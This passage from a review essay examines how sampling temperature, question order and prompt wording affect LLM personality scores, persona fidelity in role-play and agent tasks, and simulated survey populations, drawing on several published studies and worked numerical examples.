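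The model may also have misread the scale and treated 3 as the healthiest answer, which would turn an ordinary score of 10 into 53. Further questions in the same conversation could have helped to distinguish a misreading from a depressed persona, since a depressed persona should keep sounding depressed.

The mean depression score rises from 2.40 at T = 0 to 11.80 at T = 1, but one extreme run accounts for the whole increase. The other four runs at T = 1 average 1.5. A researcher who looked only at the means would report a moderate change in the default persona, even though four of the five runs barely changed.

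### A sweep up to T = 2

*Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) makes the clearest claim that temperature affects personality. Six models took the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, MythoMax L2 13B, Gemma 9B, Qwen 7B and StripedHyena 7B. As temperature rose, neuroticism fell (r = −0.59) and extraversion increased (r = 0.50), while the other three traits showed no significant relationship.

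The paper gives the step between temperatures as 1, which would make three conditions, but it also reports 21 conditions, which fits a step of 0.1. The count of 21 is probably correct. The models answered each item only once at each temperature, and the researchers acknowledge that a model might have answered differently if asked again.

They also pooled the six models. Their significance levels suggest that they averaged the models' scores and ran each regression on 21 points, one per temperature. They report the correlation of −0.19 for agreeableness as not significant, but it would have passed the usual 0.05 threshold if they had treated all 126 combinations of model and temperature as separate points. Averaging reduces the problem of single answers, since each point then combines 72 answers (12 items for each trait, from six models). But it can hide a model whose scores change in the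 opposite direction from the rest.

With 21 data points, the p-value is about 0.005 for neuroticism and about 0.02 for extraversion. Testing five traits at once raises the chance of a false positive, so the standard correction lowers the threshold to 0.01, which neuroticism meets but extraversion does not. Neither correlation measures the size of the change, because a shift of a tenth of a point can produce a strong correlation if it is steady enough. The researchers note that the scores are fairly stable up to T = 0.5 and become erratic above it.

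Chat models usually score below the midpoint on neuroticism and above it on extraversion. Huang and colleagues, for instance, found neuroticism scores of 2.70 and 1.95 and extraversion scores of 3.62 and 3.94 for two sizes of Llama 2. Higher temperatures flatten the answer probabilities, which should eventually raise a low neuroticism score and lower a high extraversion score. Surprisingly, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou report the opposite trends.

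One proposed explanation for the trends is creativity. Higher temperatures make text more varied, and some studies of people link creativity to high extraversion and low neuroticism. However, openness, the Big Five trait most directly related to creativity, had a correlation of 0.02 with temperature. The models also don't receive the temperature as input, so raising it can't put them in a more creative state.

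The questionnaire format offers a simpler explanation. Each statement had its own prompt, and the model had to reply with one digit. As long as it did, its answer probabilities at T = 1 determined how its scores changed with temperature. Neuroticism could fall as temperature rose if the most likely answers to those items were more neurotic than the average ones. At the highest temperatures, small models may also produce replies that are not digits, and the paper doesn't report how many there were or how they were handled. The trend in neuroticism may well be real, but it reflects the shape of the answer distributions rather than a calmer persona emerging at high temperature. The prompt also told the models to respond as if they were human, so the scores may not describe their default persona.

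### Refusals and failed attempts

Trait scores include only the replies that researchers can score. This matters most in Barua and colleagues' HEXACO results. They made up to 50 attempts at each temperature and stopped once they had five completed questionnaires. GPT-4 completed one at T = 0, five at T = 0.5 and two at T = 1. Because the attempts stopped at five completions, its success rate at T = 0.5 may have been higher than five in 50.

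Some of GPT-4's unusable replies explained that it was an AI without feelings. Such replies also express the default persona, and may be its most typical expression. If so, a study that discards refusals and scores the rest describes only the model's rare, atypical answers.

Only one of GPT-4's 50 questionnaire runs at T = 0 succeeded. True greedy decoding would have produced 50 identical replies, so either all the runs would have succeeded or none would. The one success probably came from rounding differences on commercial servers. GPT-4's honesty-humility score of 4.69 at T = 0, its highest at any temperature, therefore comes from a single unrepresentative run. Its score of 4.30 at T = 0.5 comes from five runs, and its score of 4.50 at T = 1 comes from two.

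Refusals can also bias a score even when there are plenty of valid replies. Suppose a cautious persona appears in 90% of runs, completes the questionnaire 2% of the time and scores 4.7 on honesty. A less guarded persona appears in the other 10%, completes it 20% of the time and scores 4.0. If every run had finished, the average honesty score would be 4.63. But more than half of the completed questionnaires come from the less guarded persona, so their average is 4.33. If temperature changes either completion rate, the score will change even if both personas stay the same and appear equally often as before.

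Other studies lost far fewer replies. Miotto and colleagues excluded 1.73% of the personality answers, mainly because GPT-3 had replied in words. One reply said that it would not panic even in an emergency, which answers a question about emotionality but gives no number. Huang and colleagues avoided most refusals by telling the models that they could only reply with numbers. *Out of One, Many* (2022) reports that the number of valid cases in simulated surveys also varies with temperature. A temperature study should therefore report how many attempts failed at each setting and what the failed replies contained.

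### Question order and wording

Huang and colleagues shuffled the questions before every run and tried six prompts, including wordings from earlier studies and one that told the model to explain its answers step by step. The effect of temperature can therefore be compared with the effects of question order and prompt on the same model and questionnaire. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest average score for each trait, and the standard deviation between the ten shuffled runs at T = 0.

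| Trait | Range across three temperatures | Range across six prompts | Standard deviation with shuffled questions, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Extraversion | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Agreeableness | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Neuroticism | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

The prompt made more difference than the temperature for every trait. Part of this gap is an artefact, because the averages for six prompts will usually spread about 1.5 times as far as those for three temperatures by chance alone. That could explain the small gap in neuroticism, but not the large one in openness. Huang and colleagues consider the prompts to have no significant influence overall, but asking for step-by-step explanations raised openness from 4.15 to 4.62, a difference of nearly four standard errors.

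Question order also appears to matter more than temperature. At T = 0, the ten runs should differ only because of the shuffled questions and small server variations, and their standard deviations ranged from 0.18 to 0.38. At T = 0.8, which adds random sampling, they ranged from 0.17 to 0.26. Since random sampling did not increase the spread between runs, most of the spread probably came from question order.

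Question order can change a model's scores even under greedy decoding, because the earlier questions and answers are part of the text that the model continues. An item about parties may get a different rating after ten items about worry than it does when it comes first. A researcher who uses one fixed order at T = 0 will get very stable scores, but another fixed order might give different scores that are just as stable.

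The order of the answer options can also affect which ones a model chooses. In *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023), the smallest version of GPT-2 chose "very accurate" for 97% of the items when the options appeared in their original order and for 78% in one of the other orders. GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger base model, chose "very inaccurate" for 99% of the items under an order that led GPT-2 to choose "very accurate" almost every time.

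These models gave the same answer to nearly every item, regardless of its content, and reverse scoring turned that answer into a mixture of 5s and 1s. GPT-2 scored 5 on 56% to 59% of the items and 1 on the rest, for an unremarkable average between 3.2 and 3.4. Without the individual answers, this average would not reveal that the model agreed with nearly everything.

The choice of questionnaire can affect scores more than temperature does. In *RealBehavior*, text-davinci-003 scored 2.61 for emotional stability on one questionnaire and 3.77 on another, although both are meant to measure the same trait. The 1.16-point difference is more than eight times the largest standard deviation found across temperatures. A finding that a model becomes more or less emotionally stable at high temperature is therefore weak evidence about the model unless it holds on more than one questionnaire.

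### Whether the answers have a human trait structure

A trait score combines answers to several items on the assumption that they measure the same trait. People who say they enjoy parties also tend to say they start conversations, and psychologists treat this pattern as a sign that both answers reflect extraversion. If a model at T = 1 produced a different human-like persona on each run, the same pattern should appear across its completed questionnaires.

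Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, looked for this pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of GPT-4. They collected 401 responses from each model and drew the temperature for each response at random from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. Most temperatures occurred several times, but they allowed T = 0 only once. For comparison, they analysed responses from 365 people in a sample chosen to represent the UK population. The models and the people answered the 60-item HEXACO and a 42-item questionnaire about dark traits such as sadistic cruelty.

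The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. A confirmatory analysis tests whether the answers fit the groups expected from a theory, while an exploratory analysis looks for groups without specifying them in advance. In the confirmatory analysis, the human answers fitted the six HEXACO traits only moderately well, but an exploratory analysis grouped most items as expected from the theory.

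The human structure did not appear in the models:

- The newer GPT-4 model gave the same answer to some items in all 401 responses, so the researchers couldn't run a factor analysis on it.
- GPT-3.5 Turbo's HEXACO answers led to an impossible solution with correlations above 1.
- The calculation for the older GPT-4 model's HEXACO answers never settled on a solution.
- On the dark-trait questionnaire, neither of those two models' answers had enough shared structure to justify the analysis.

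Peereboom and colleagues conclude that questionnaires made for people don't measure the same traits in these models, and that the traits may not exist in them at all. The result is strong evidence against treating a model's average score like a person's. It is weaker evidence about whether a model contains several personas, because the researchers varied the responses by drawing new temperatures, which changes the amount of randomness in the same model's answers without creating a respondent with a different character. If the default persona has nearly all the weight, as may happen after post-training (section 2), the runs will differ mostly by noise, which has no trait structure.

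The size of the differences between runs fits this explanation. In Huang and colleagues' experiment at T = 0.8, GPT-3.5 Turbo's extraversion score had a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with 0.9 in their human sample. If one persona answered eight items independently, with the probabilities in the first row of this section's opening table, its score would have a standard deviation of about 0.27 at T = 1. The observed spread is smaller, so a single persona could account for it.

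Asking each questionnaire item separately can also remove correlations between traits that the model would otherwise show. Miotto and colleagues asked GPT-3 the items this way and found no correlation stronger than 0.15 between its six traits. Correlations close to zero were to be expected, because no persona could carry over from one answer to another.

*RealBehavior* seems at first to contradict these findings. The researchers treated their three models, run at different temperatures, as the respondents and calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items for a trait vary together. Alpha was at least as high as in people for agreeableness and conscientiousness, but negative for extraversion. The researchers attribute this difference to post-training, which rewards harmless behaviour and so may shape agreeableness and conscientiousness more than the other traits.

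Their own scores suggest a more basic reason. On the 120-item questionnaire, alpha follows the size of the difference between the three models.

| Trait | Difference between highest and lowest model | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.08 | −2.64 |
| Emotional stability | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Openness | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Agreeableness | 1.54 | 0.95 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.72 | 0.98 |

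On the 100-item questionnaire, too, alpha was higher for traits on which the models differed more. When a newer model scores much higher on a trait, most of that trait's items rise together and alpha is high. Extraversion barely differed between the models, so respondents differed mainly in temperature, and the extraversion items showed no tendency to move together. Unlike changing the temperature, changing the model produced something that resembled differences between people.

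## Assigned personas in role-play, interviews and agent tasks

When a prompt assigns a model a persona, researchers can measure fidelity, which is how often its answers fit that persona, as well as repeatability. A low temperature raises repeatability, but it raises fidelity only if the in-character answer was already the most likely one.

Suppose a researcher tells two models to play an introvert and asks each whether it wants to go to a party. At a temperature of 1, the first model declines, as an introvert might, 60% of the time, and the second declines 40% of the time.

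| | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model in character | 100% | 69% | 60% | 55% |
| Second model in character | 0% | 31% | 40% | 45% |
| Same answer twice, either model | 100% | 57% | 52% | 51% |

The two models are equally repeatable at every temperature, so we can't use repeatability to tell which one plays the introvert better. Lowering the temperature makes the first model more faithful to the persona and the second less faithful.

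### Assigned personality types

*Open Models, Closed Minds?* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2024) tested 12 open models at T = 0.01, which is close to greedy decoding, and at T = 0.7. It used a free 60-question version of the Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 types by four either-or preferences. With no assigned persona, most of the models came out as ENFJ at T = 0.01. People of this type are extraverted (E), prefer intuition to sensing (N) and feeling to thinking (F), and like to settle plans rather than leave them open (J, for judging).

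The researchers then assigned each type in turn. The prompt described the type's strengths, typical careers and behaviour under stress, and each model took the test 30 times for each type at each temperature. The table shows how often the result matched the assigned type.

| Model | T = 0.01 | T = 0.7 | Results at T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR | 78.5% | 74.4% | Matched 12 of the 16 types every time |
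| Dolphin | 65.4% | 63.3% | Matched 10 types every time |
| NeuralChat | 57.7% | 49.8% | Matched 9 types every time |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.7% | 47.9% | Matched 8 types every time |
| Phi-3 | 29.8% | 27.1% | ENFJ or ENFP for most assignments |
| Llama 2 13B | 28.3% | 26.5% | Always ENFJ for 7 assignments |
| Falcon | 19.0% | 7.9% | Mostly ESTJ |
| Gemma | 18.8% | 19.6% | ENFJ or ENFP for most assignments |
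| Mistral | 6.2% | 6.2% | Always ESFJ |
| Mixtral | 6.2% | 6.0% | INFJ or ENFJ, about equally often |
| Vicuna | 6.2% | 12.0% | Always ENFJ |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.2% | 9.8% | Always ENFJ for 9 assignments |

At the higher temperature, accuracy was lower for eight models, higher for three and the same for one. The average fell only from 31% to 29%. If temperature had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. Several of the models also descend from Mistral, so they are not independent tests. The results give little support to a general rule that a low temperature keeps a model in character.

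The best models also failed in a repeatable way. When SOLAR, Dolphin, NeuralChat or Llama 3 8B missed an assigned type at T = 0.01, it mostly repeated a single wrong type. The second model in the party example fails in the same way, because its greedy answer is always out of character.

The score of 6.2% is one in sixteen, which is what any model gets if it ignores the assigned type, because whatever type it produces will be correct for one of the sixteen assignments. Temperature can't change the score of such a model, even if it changes the persona completely. Mistral always came out as ESFJ at T = 0.01 and mostly as ENFJ at T = 0.7, yet its accuracy was the same at both settings.

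Mistral's new type may not be a new persona either. La Cava and Tagarelli asked each question separately, and the test converts a continuous score into one of two letters. If the model's most likely answers fall slightly on the sensing side and its average answers fall slightly on the intuition side, the letter will change with temperature even though the underlying probabilities stay the same.

Percentage changes on a Big Five questionnaire were similarly misleading. Telling Llama 3 8B to be highly neurotic raised its neuroticism score by 233% at T = 0.01 but by only 151% at T = 0.7. These percentages are relative to the model's default score at the same temperature, which was 27% higher at T = 0.7. They imply that the assigned persona scored 5.0 out of 5 at T = 0.01 and about 4.8 at T = 0.7. A score of 5.0 requires the most extreme answer to every item, so almost any added variation would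 lower it.

The paper lists top-p as 50 and top-k as 1, but a top-k of 1 would mean greedy decoding at both temperatures. Since the results did change with temperature, the two values were probably swapped.

### Asking persona agents the same questions again

A persona agent is a model that stands in for a particular person, such as a patient or a survey respondent. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents with a method based on police interrogation. The software asks ten questions about basics such as age, work and family, then asks 40 more that build on the agent's answers, and finally repeats the first ten. The researchers interrogated 63 people and eight groups of ten agents.

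In a further test, they cleared the conversation and asked the ten basic questions again in a new session. They did this once at T = 1 with the questions in a fixed order, and once using greedy decoding with the questions in shuffled order. The table shows the share of answers that matched between sessions.

| Agent group | How it gets its persona | T = 1, fixed order | Greedy, shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
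| DeepPersona | Prompt or retrieved notes | 92% | 95% |
| Human Simulacra | Prompt or retrieved notes | 87% | 91% |
| Nemotron | Prompt or retrieved notes | 84% | 89% |
| Descriptive Persona | Prompt or retrieved notes | 82% | 83% |
| Twin-2K-500 | Prompt or retrieved notes | 79% | 83% |
| OpenCharacter | Fine-tuning | 59% | 40% |
| Consistent LLM | Fine-tuning | 31% | 15% |

The eighth group, from the commercial service Character.ai, matched 55% of the time at its default setting, and the researchers could not test it with greedy decoding. The five groups at the top of the table gained one to five points, but no gain was much larger than its standard error. The two fine-tuned groups lost 16 and 19 points, or about two standard errors each.

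Kim and colleagues changed the temperature and the question order together, so the table can't show how much either change did alone. The Nemotron agents, for example, went from 84% to 89%. Greedy decoding raised their score by 14 points if shuffling the questions at T = 1 would have cut it to 75%, but by only five if shuffling would have made no difference. To distinguish these cases, they would have needed a run at T = 1 with shuffled questions.

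The mismatches that remain under greedy decoding must come mainly from shuffling the questions, as they probably did in Huang and colleagues' questionnaire runs, though server differences and mistakes by the model that compared the answers may add a few. Kim and colleagues conclude that question order alone can make an agent describe itself inconsistently. Question order probably explains why the fine-tuned agents did worse, since greedy decoding should have made them more repeatable.

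### Choosing the next task

Questionnaires and interviews test how a persona describes itself, but an agent can also express a persona through its actions. Newsham and Prince (2025), in *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents*, study agents that keep attackers busy by imitating office workers on decoy computer systems. They gave each agent a to-do list for a working day and repeatedly asked which task it would do next, until it had finished them all. They used 500 lists and ten personas, one high and one low on each Big Five trait, plus a neutral condition with no persona.

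The personas changed the agents' choices in ways that fit the assigned traits. GPT-4o moved work such as email and planning towards the start of the day when given a conscientious persona, but put reading, personal time and social media first when given an unconscientious one.

The researchers varied the temperature only in the neutral condition, from 0 to 1.6. They used edit distance to measure how far each agent's list differed from the original, counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one order into the other. They scaled this distance from 0 (an unchanged list) to 1 (the greatest possible change).

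| Model and condition | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no persona | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no persona | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Either model, any persona | not tested | 0.46 or more | not tested |

Every persona moved the agents further from the original list than the highest temperature did. However, edit distance doesn't measure character, because GPT-3.5 Turbo rearranged the list heavily with or without a persona, scoring 0.78 without one and between 0.80 and 0.86 with one.

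Newsham and Prince tested the personas only at T = 1, so their results don't show whether a conscientious agent stays conscientious at T = 0 or T = 1.6. In the neutral sweep, agents followed a given order more loosely as temperature rose. An agent with a persona might do the same, or it might keep putting work first but vary which work task it chose. The paper is also inconsistent about one similarity score, which falls with temperature in the text but rises from 0.32 to 0.45 in the table. The edit distance changes in the same direction in both.

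### Agreement between two agents

In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025) varied both persona and temperature. Their agents labelled 579 passages from online mathematics tutoring, using eight labels such as "greeting" and "encouragement". Two agents running on the same model labelled each passage independently, then discussed any disagreement, and a third agent decided if they couldn't settle it. Each of the two had a bold, empathetic or balanced persona. The researchers tested six open models at T = 0, 0.5 and 1.

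Higher temperatures made immediate agreement less likely in all six models. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of immediate agreement by an estimated 0.07 to 0.59, depending on the model. By these estimates, a pair that agreed at once on 90% of passages at T = 0 would do so on 39% to 84% at T = 1.

Part of this effect is repetition, because at T = 0 two agents with the same model, persona and instructions should give the same labels. Pairs with different personas are more informative, because at T = 0 the persona is the main difference between the two agents. In four of the six models, these pairs were less likely to agree immediately than pairs with matching personas.

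In Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3, this difference disappeared as the temperature rose. Giving the agents different personas multiplied the odds of immediate agreement by 0.54 and 0.67 at T = 0. With the reported interaction effects included, these multipliers rise to about 1.06 and 1.18 at T = 1. At the higher temperature, pairs with matching personas also disagreed often, so a difference in persona no longer stood out. This is similar to the prediction in Section 2 that, in a mixture of speakers, sampling noise makes an extravert and an introvert harder to tell apart.

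The personas had no significant effect on how well the final labels matched those of human coders. Higher temperatures reduced accuracy slightly in two models and had no significant effect in the other four. Accuracy may be too insensitive to show much of an effect, because most labels are rare. Based on how often the human coders used each label, an agent that never applied any label would have matched them on about 92% of yes-or-no decisions, compared with 82% to 90% for the six models' final labels.

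### Writing style

A model can also take on a persona without being given a description of one, by continuing a text in its author's style. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of English and Czech texts from many genres and compared the continuations with what the human authors had written. They counted grammatical features that tend to occur together, such as past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, which are both common in storytelling. They used the counts to score each text on six dimensions of style for English and eight for Czech.

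The researchers found no systematic difference between T = 0 and T = 1 in either language. When they grouped the English results by similarity, results from the same model at the two temperatures often ended up together. Changing the prompt made a larger difference. With the long instructions that ChatGPT used at the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo's writing was more similar to GPT-4's than to its own writing with a short prompt.

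There were exceptions. GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode, which continues a text rather than responding to it as a conversation, came close to the human authors at T = 1 but ranked second to last among the English results at T = 0. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo resembled each other at T = 1 but fell into different groups at T = 0. In Czech, some models repeated one sentence or paragraph indefinitely at T = 0. Milička and colleagues had to exclude them at that setting, so the Czech comparison omits the cases in which greedy decoding worked worst.

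The comparison also averages over collections of texts. If a higher temperature made some continuations more formal and others less so, the average could stay the same. The study is good evidence that temperature doesn't push most models towards a particular style, but weaker evidence that it leaves each text's implied author unchanged.

### Drift during a conversation

An agent can lose its assigned persona during a task. In *LLM Agents in Interaction*, Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) ran GPT-3.5 at a fixed temperature of 0.7 with two opposite personas, a "creative" one high on all Big Five traits and an "analytical" one low on all five. After writing one story of about 800 words, the creative agents kept their trait scores, but the analytical agents' scores rose on every trait. A return to the default assistant persona could explain the rise in agreeableness and conscientiousness. It explains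 the rise in neuroticism less well, since chat models usually score low on that trait.

Sampling noise alone is an unlikely cause, because both groups used the same temperature and only one of them drifted. The model may have given the personas different probabilities. If the analytical one was less probable, a few hundred words of story could have been enough to make another speaker more likely.

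Kim and colleagues found in their interrogations that a long conversation can make a persona more consistent or less. When asked the same questions again, the Descriptive Persona agents gave matching answers 98% of the time in the same conversation, compared with 82% in a new session at T = 1. This gap could come from a mixture of personas or from copying (see section 2). OpenCharacter's answers matched less often in the same conversation (14%) than in a new one (59%). In the worst cases, agents changed basic facts, such as giving a birth year of 1999 and later 1944.

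Consistent LLM, which had the lowest score between sessions, comes from a project designed to prevent drift. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to play patients, students and conversation partners. They rewarded replies that another model judged consistent with the persona or with earlier lines, and report that this reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. Under interrogation, the resulting agents rarely contradicted themselves, but they gave a substantive answer to only 20% of the questions. Kim and colleagues found that many of the agents' replies were unrelated to the question, which can help an agent avoid contradictions without playing its persona convincingly.

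Abdulhai and colleagues describe a simulated patient with depression who becomes cheerful after a single exchange, and they suggest that post-training favours cheerful personas. A lower temperature could prevent this if the recovery began with an unlikely word. But if the cheerful reply is the model's most likely one, greedy decoding will produce it at the same point in every run. A researcher who checks only whether the transcripts match will then judge the simulation reliable, even though the patient stops acting depressed in every run.

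## Simulated survey respondents at low and high temperature

A simulated survey needs many personas who disagree with one another about as much as real people do, whereas in role-play a researcher usually wants one persona to stay the same. The model answers fixed-choice questions as each person in turn, and the researcher compares the results with human answers. Some randomness may help, because people with the same background often answer differently, but too much would hide the differences between backgrounds.

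### GPT-3 and American voters

In *Out of One, Many*, GPT-3 imitated 4,270 people who had taken part in the 2016 American National Election Studies, a survey of political opinion. The researchers wrote each person's real answers to eleven questions, on topics such as age, party and church attendance, into a prompt laid out as an interview. GPT-3 then predicted the person's answer to a twelfth question, and the researchers repeated this until it had predicted each answer from the other eleven.

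The main results come from T = 0.7, but the researchers also ran the whole survey once at T = 0.001 and once at T = 1. At T = 0.001, GPT-3 described every respondent as white.

This result shows how a low temperature can replace a population with its most common member. The prompts came from real people of several races, but at T = 0.001 GPT-3 almost always gives the most probable answer, and no respondent's other eleven answers made "Black", "Asian" or "Hispanic" more likely than "white". Even a group that makes up a fifth of the population can therefore disappear completely from the simulated responses if it is never the most likely answer for any individual.

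The same distortion was already strong at T = 0.7, as the researchers' figures for respondents with a full set of answers show.

| | Human respondents | GPT-3 at T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 80.3% | 97.4% |
| Black | 7.7% | 2.3% |
| Hispanic | 8.9% | 0.1% |
| Male | 48.1% | 75.9% |
| Graduate degree | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Voters who chose neither Trump nor Clinton | 7.8% | 52.3% |

Temperature explains only part of this. If GPT-3 had given every respondent the same probabilities, sampling at T = 1 instead of T = 0.7 would still have made about 91% of them white. GPT-3's most common group also differed from the survey's, since it made three quarters of the respondents men when slightly more than half were women.

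The researchers were mainly interested in the links between answers, such as the tendency of conservatives to vote Republican. They measured these with Cramér's V, which runs from 0, when one answer gives no information about another, to 1, when it gives complete information. For each pair of questions, they subtracted the human value from GPT-3's.

| GPT-3's V minus the human V | T = 0.001 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
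|---|---|---|---|
| Average | +0.059 | −0.026 | −0.031 |
| Standard deviation | 0.141 | 0.068 | 0.070 |
| Largest overstatement | 0.700 | 0.168 | 0.119 |
| Respondents with complete data | 2,518 | 1,782 | 1,022 |

A low temperature can exaggerate a link or erase it, depending on whether the groups have different most likely answers. Suppose 60% of churchgoers and 40% of other people support a party, and the two groups are equally large. V is then 0.2. If the model always gives each person's most likely answer, every churchgoer supports the party and nobody else does, so V rises to 1. But if the question is about race, and 90% of one group and 70% of the other are white, the model answers "white" for everyone. This leaves no link to measure, which is why the researchers had to leave race out of the calculation at T = 0.001.

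At the two higher temperatures, GPT-3 slightly understated the links on average, but the errors on some individual links were larger and went in both directions. For example, interest in politics and discussing politics had a V of 0.40 among the human respondents but only 0.16 in GPT-3's answers at T = 0.7. The researchers consider the difference between T = 0.7 and T = 1 minimal, and with one run at each temperature it could easily be chance.

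Choosing the most likely answer does less harm when the prompt contains enough information. In another part of the study, the researchers recorded the probability that each simulated person had voted for the Republican candidate and counted anything above 50% as a Republican vote, which amounts to greedy decoding between two candidates. The simulated votes still varied because the prompts included each person's party and ideology. In 2016, the predicted vote matched the real one for 87% of respondents overall and 97% of strong partisans, but only 62% of independents who leaned towards neither party.

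### What each measure rewards

The same rule can match 87% of individual votes and still produce an entirely white population, because the two results measure different things. The studies in this section use four main kinds of measure, and temperature affects each one differently: average answers, the spread of answers, correlations between answers, and accuracy for individual people.

Suppose half of a simulated population is religious and half is not, and everyone rates two statements about faith from 1 to 5. The religious half gives ratings of 1 through 5 with probabilities 0.01, 0.04, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.20. The other half has the same probabilities in reverse order. The model rates the two statements in separate prompts.

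| | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer, religious half | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.94 | 3.66 |
| Variance, whole population | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.48 | 1.66 |
| Correlation between the two statements | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Exact match with the real person's answer | 60% | 54% | 42% | 33% |

The last row assumes that the real people answer according to the T = 1 probabilities.

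A model's score on a measure of average answers depends on how closely its average for each group matches that of the real respondents. Random variation has little effect on the score because it largely cancels out over many draws, but higher temperatures also flatten the probabilities, which shifts the average itself (see section 3).

Variance increases with any disagreement, including disagreement from random choice, so in this example it rises with temperature even as the two halves of the population become more alike.

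Correlations between survey answers measure how consistently a model pairs answers that belong together. At T = 2, a simulated religious respondent who rates one statement highly may rate a related one low by chance, which weakens the correlation. Greedy decoding removes this randomness and makes the correlation perfect, which is also unrealistic because answers in a real population vary.

Individual accuracy measures how often the model's answer exactly matches each person's. Sampling can only lower the expected number of matches compared with always giving the best guess, so this measure favours greedy decoding even though the resulting answers look nothing like those of a population.

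A single temperature may not match all four. If the real population had a variance of 1.7 and a correlation of 0.6, T = 2 would come close to the variance but get the correlation badly wrong, while T = 1 would do the reverse. A researcher who tuned the temperature to match only the variance would choose T = 2 and lose most of the correlation between answers.

### Average answers and spread

Two studies from 2026 used the World Values Survey to test the effects of temperature. The survey asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, family and politics. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making Phi-3, a small open model, answer as a member of a demographic group. One was a persona prompt, such as an instruction to answer as a person born and raised in Germany. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of add-ons to Phi-3 trained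 on Reddit posts by members of each group. The study covered ten groups and 193 questions, with 500 answers to each question.

The researchers measured the distance between the simulated and human answers, from 0 to 1. For ordered answers, this distance is the average number of steps the simulated answers would have to move to match the human distribution, divided by the length of the answer scale. They also measured the variance of the answers, divided by the square of that length.

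| Temperature | Persona prompt: distance | Persona prompt: variance | OpinionGPT: distance | OpinionGPT: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.235 | 0.068 | 0.223 | 0.104 |
| 0.8 | 0.224 | 0.073 | 0.205 | 0.108 |
| 1.0 | 0.213 | 0.078 | 0.192 | 0.112 |

Both methods came closer to the human answers with each increase in temperature. The persona prompts still produced too little variety at T = 1, with variance well below OpinionGPT's at T = 0.6. The choice of method therefore affected variance more than temperature did.

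At T = 0.9, the setting for the main experiments, OpinionGPT's answers already varied more than the human ones in many groups, yet their distance from the human answers kept falling as the temperature and the variance rose further. The distance measure may explain this, because making badly placed answers more random can reduce their distance. For example, if 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of people choose the answers 1 to 5, a model that always answers 4 has a distance of 0.30. A model that picks each number from 1 to 5 with equal probability has a distance of only 0.10, even though its answers contain no information about people's opinions.

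The order of the answer options also had a large effect. When Williams and colleagues reversed it, the average answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Varying the temperature across the whole range tested changed the distance from the human answers by at most 0.03. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that researchers should check the order of the options before adjusting the temperature.

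The second study, *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026), looked more closely at average answers. It covered 12 models, including versions of GPT 5.4 and Gemma 4, and ten countries, from Ghana to Iceland. It built each persona by turning a real person's answers to ten questions about values into short descriptions, then tested the persona on 35 other questions. The study read the probability of each permitted answer directly from the model instead of sampling, so its results contain no sampling noise or invalid answers.

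Lowering the temperature made the predicted national averages less accurate with every kind of prompt tested. A temperature of 0.3, which Miranda and Balbi had used in an earlier simulation of American opinion, gave worse results than the default of 1. This is because a persona's most likely answer differs from its average one (see section 3). A low temperature favours the most likely answer, and over thousands of personas this discards information about how close each decision was.

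Most of the simulated populations were also less varied than the human ones, even with the value personas. Raising the temperature would add variety but pull the averages towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore add a second adjustment to the temperature formula. They give answer k, with value r_k, a probability proportional to

p_k^(1/T) · exp(β · r_k)

where p_k is its original probability and β is a number chosen to keep the average at its original value. A positive β makes the higher answers more likely, and a negative one makes the lower answers more likely. The table applies this to the questionnaire item from section 1, for which β is about 0.21.

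| Setting | Probabilities of answers 1 to 5 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 2%, 8%, 20%, 50%, 20% | 3.78 | 0.85 |
| T = 2 | 7%, 14%, 22%, 35%, 22% | 3.51 | 1.39 |
| T = 2 with the adjustment | 4%, 10%, 19%, 38%, 29% | 3.78 | 1.20 |

The researchers estimated T for each question from all the other questions, to avoid tuning it on the one they were testing. The variances then came much closer to the human ones, while the accuracy of the averages stayed the same by design. The method separates two effects that ordinary temperature combines. But it adds variety by making the same personas less predictable, so a good match on both averages and variances does not guarantee that the personas' opinions fit together as real people's do.

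### Correlations between answers

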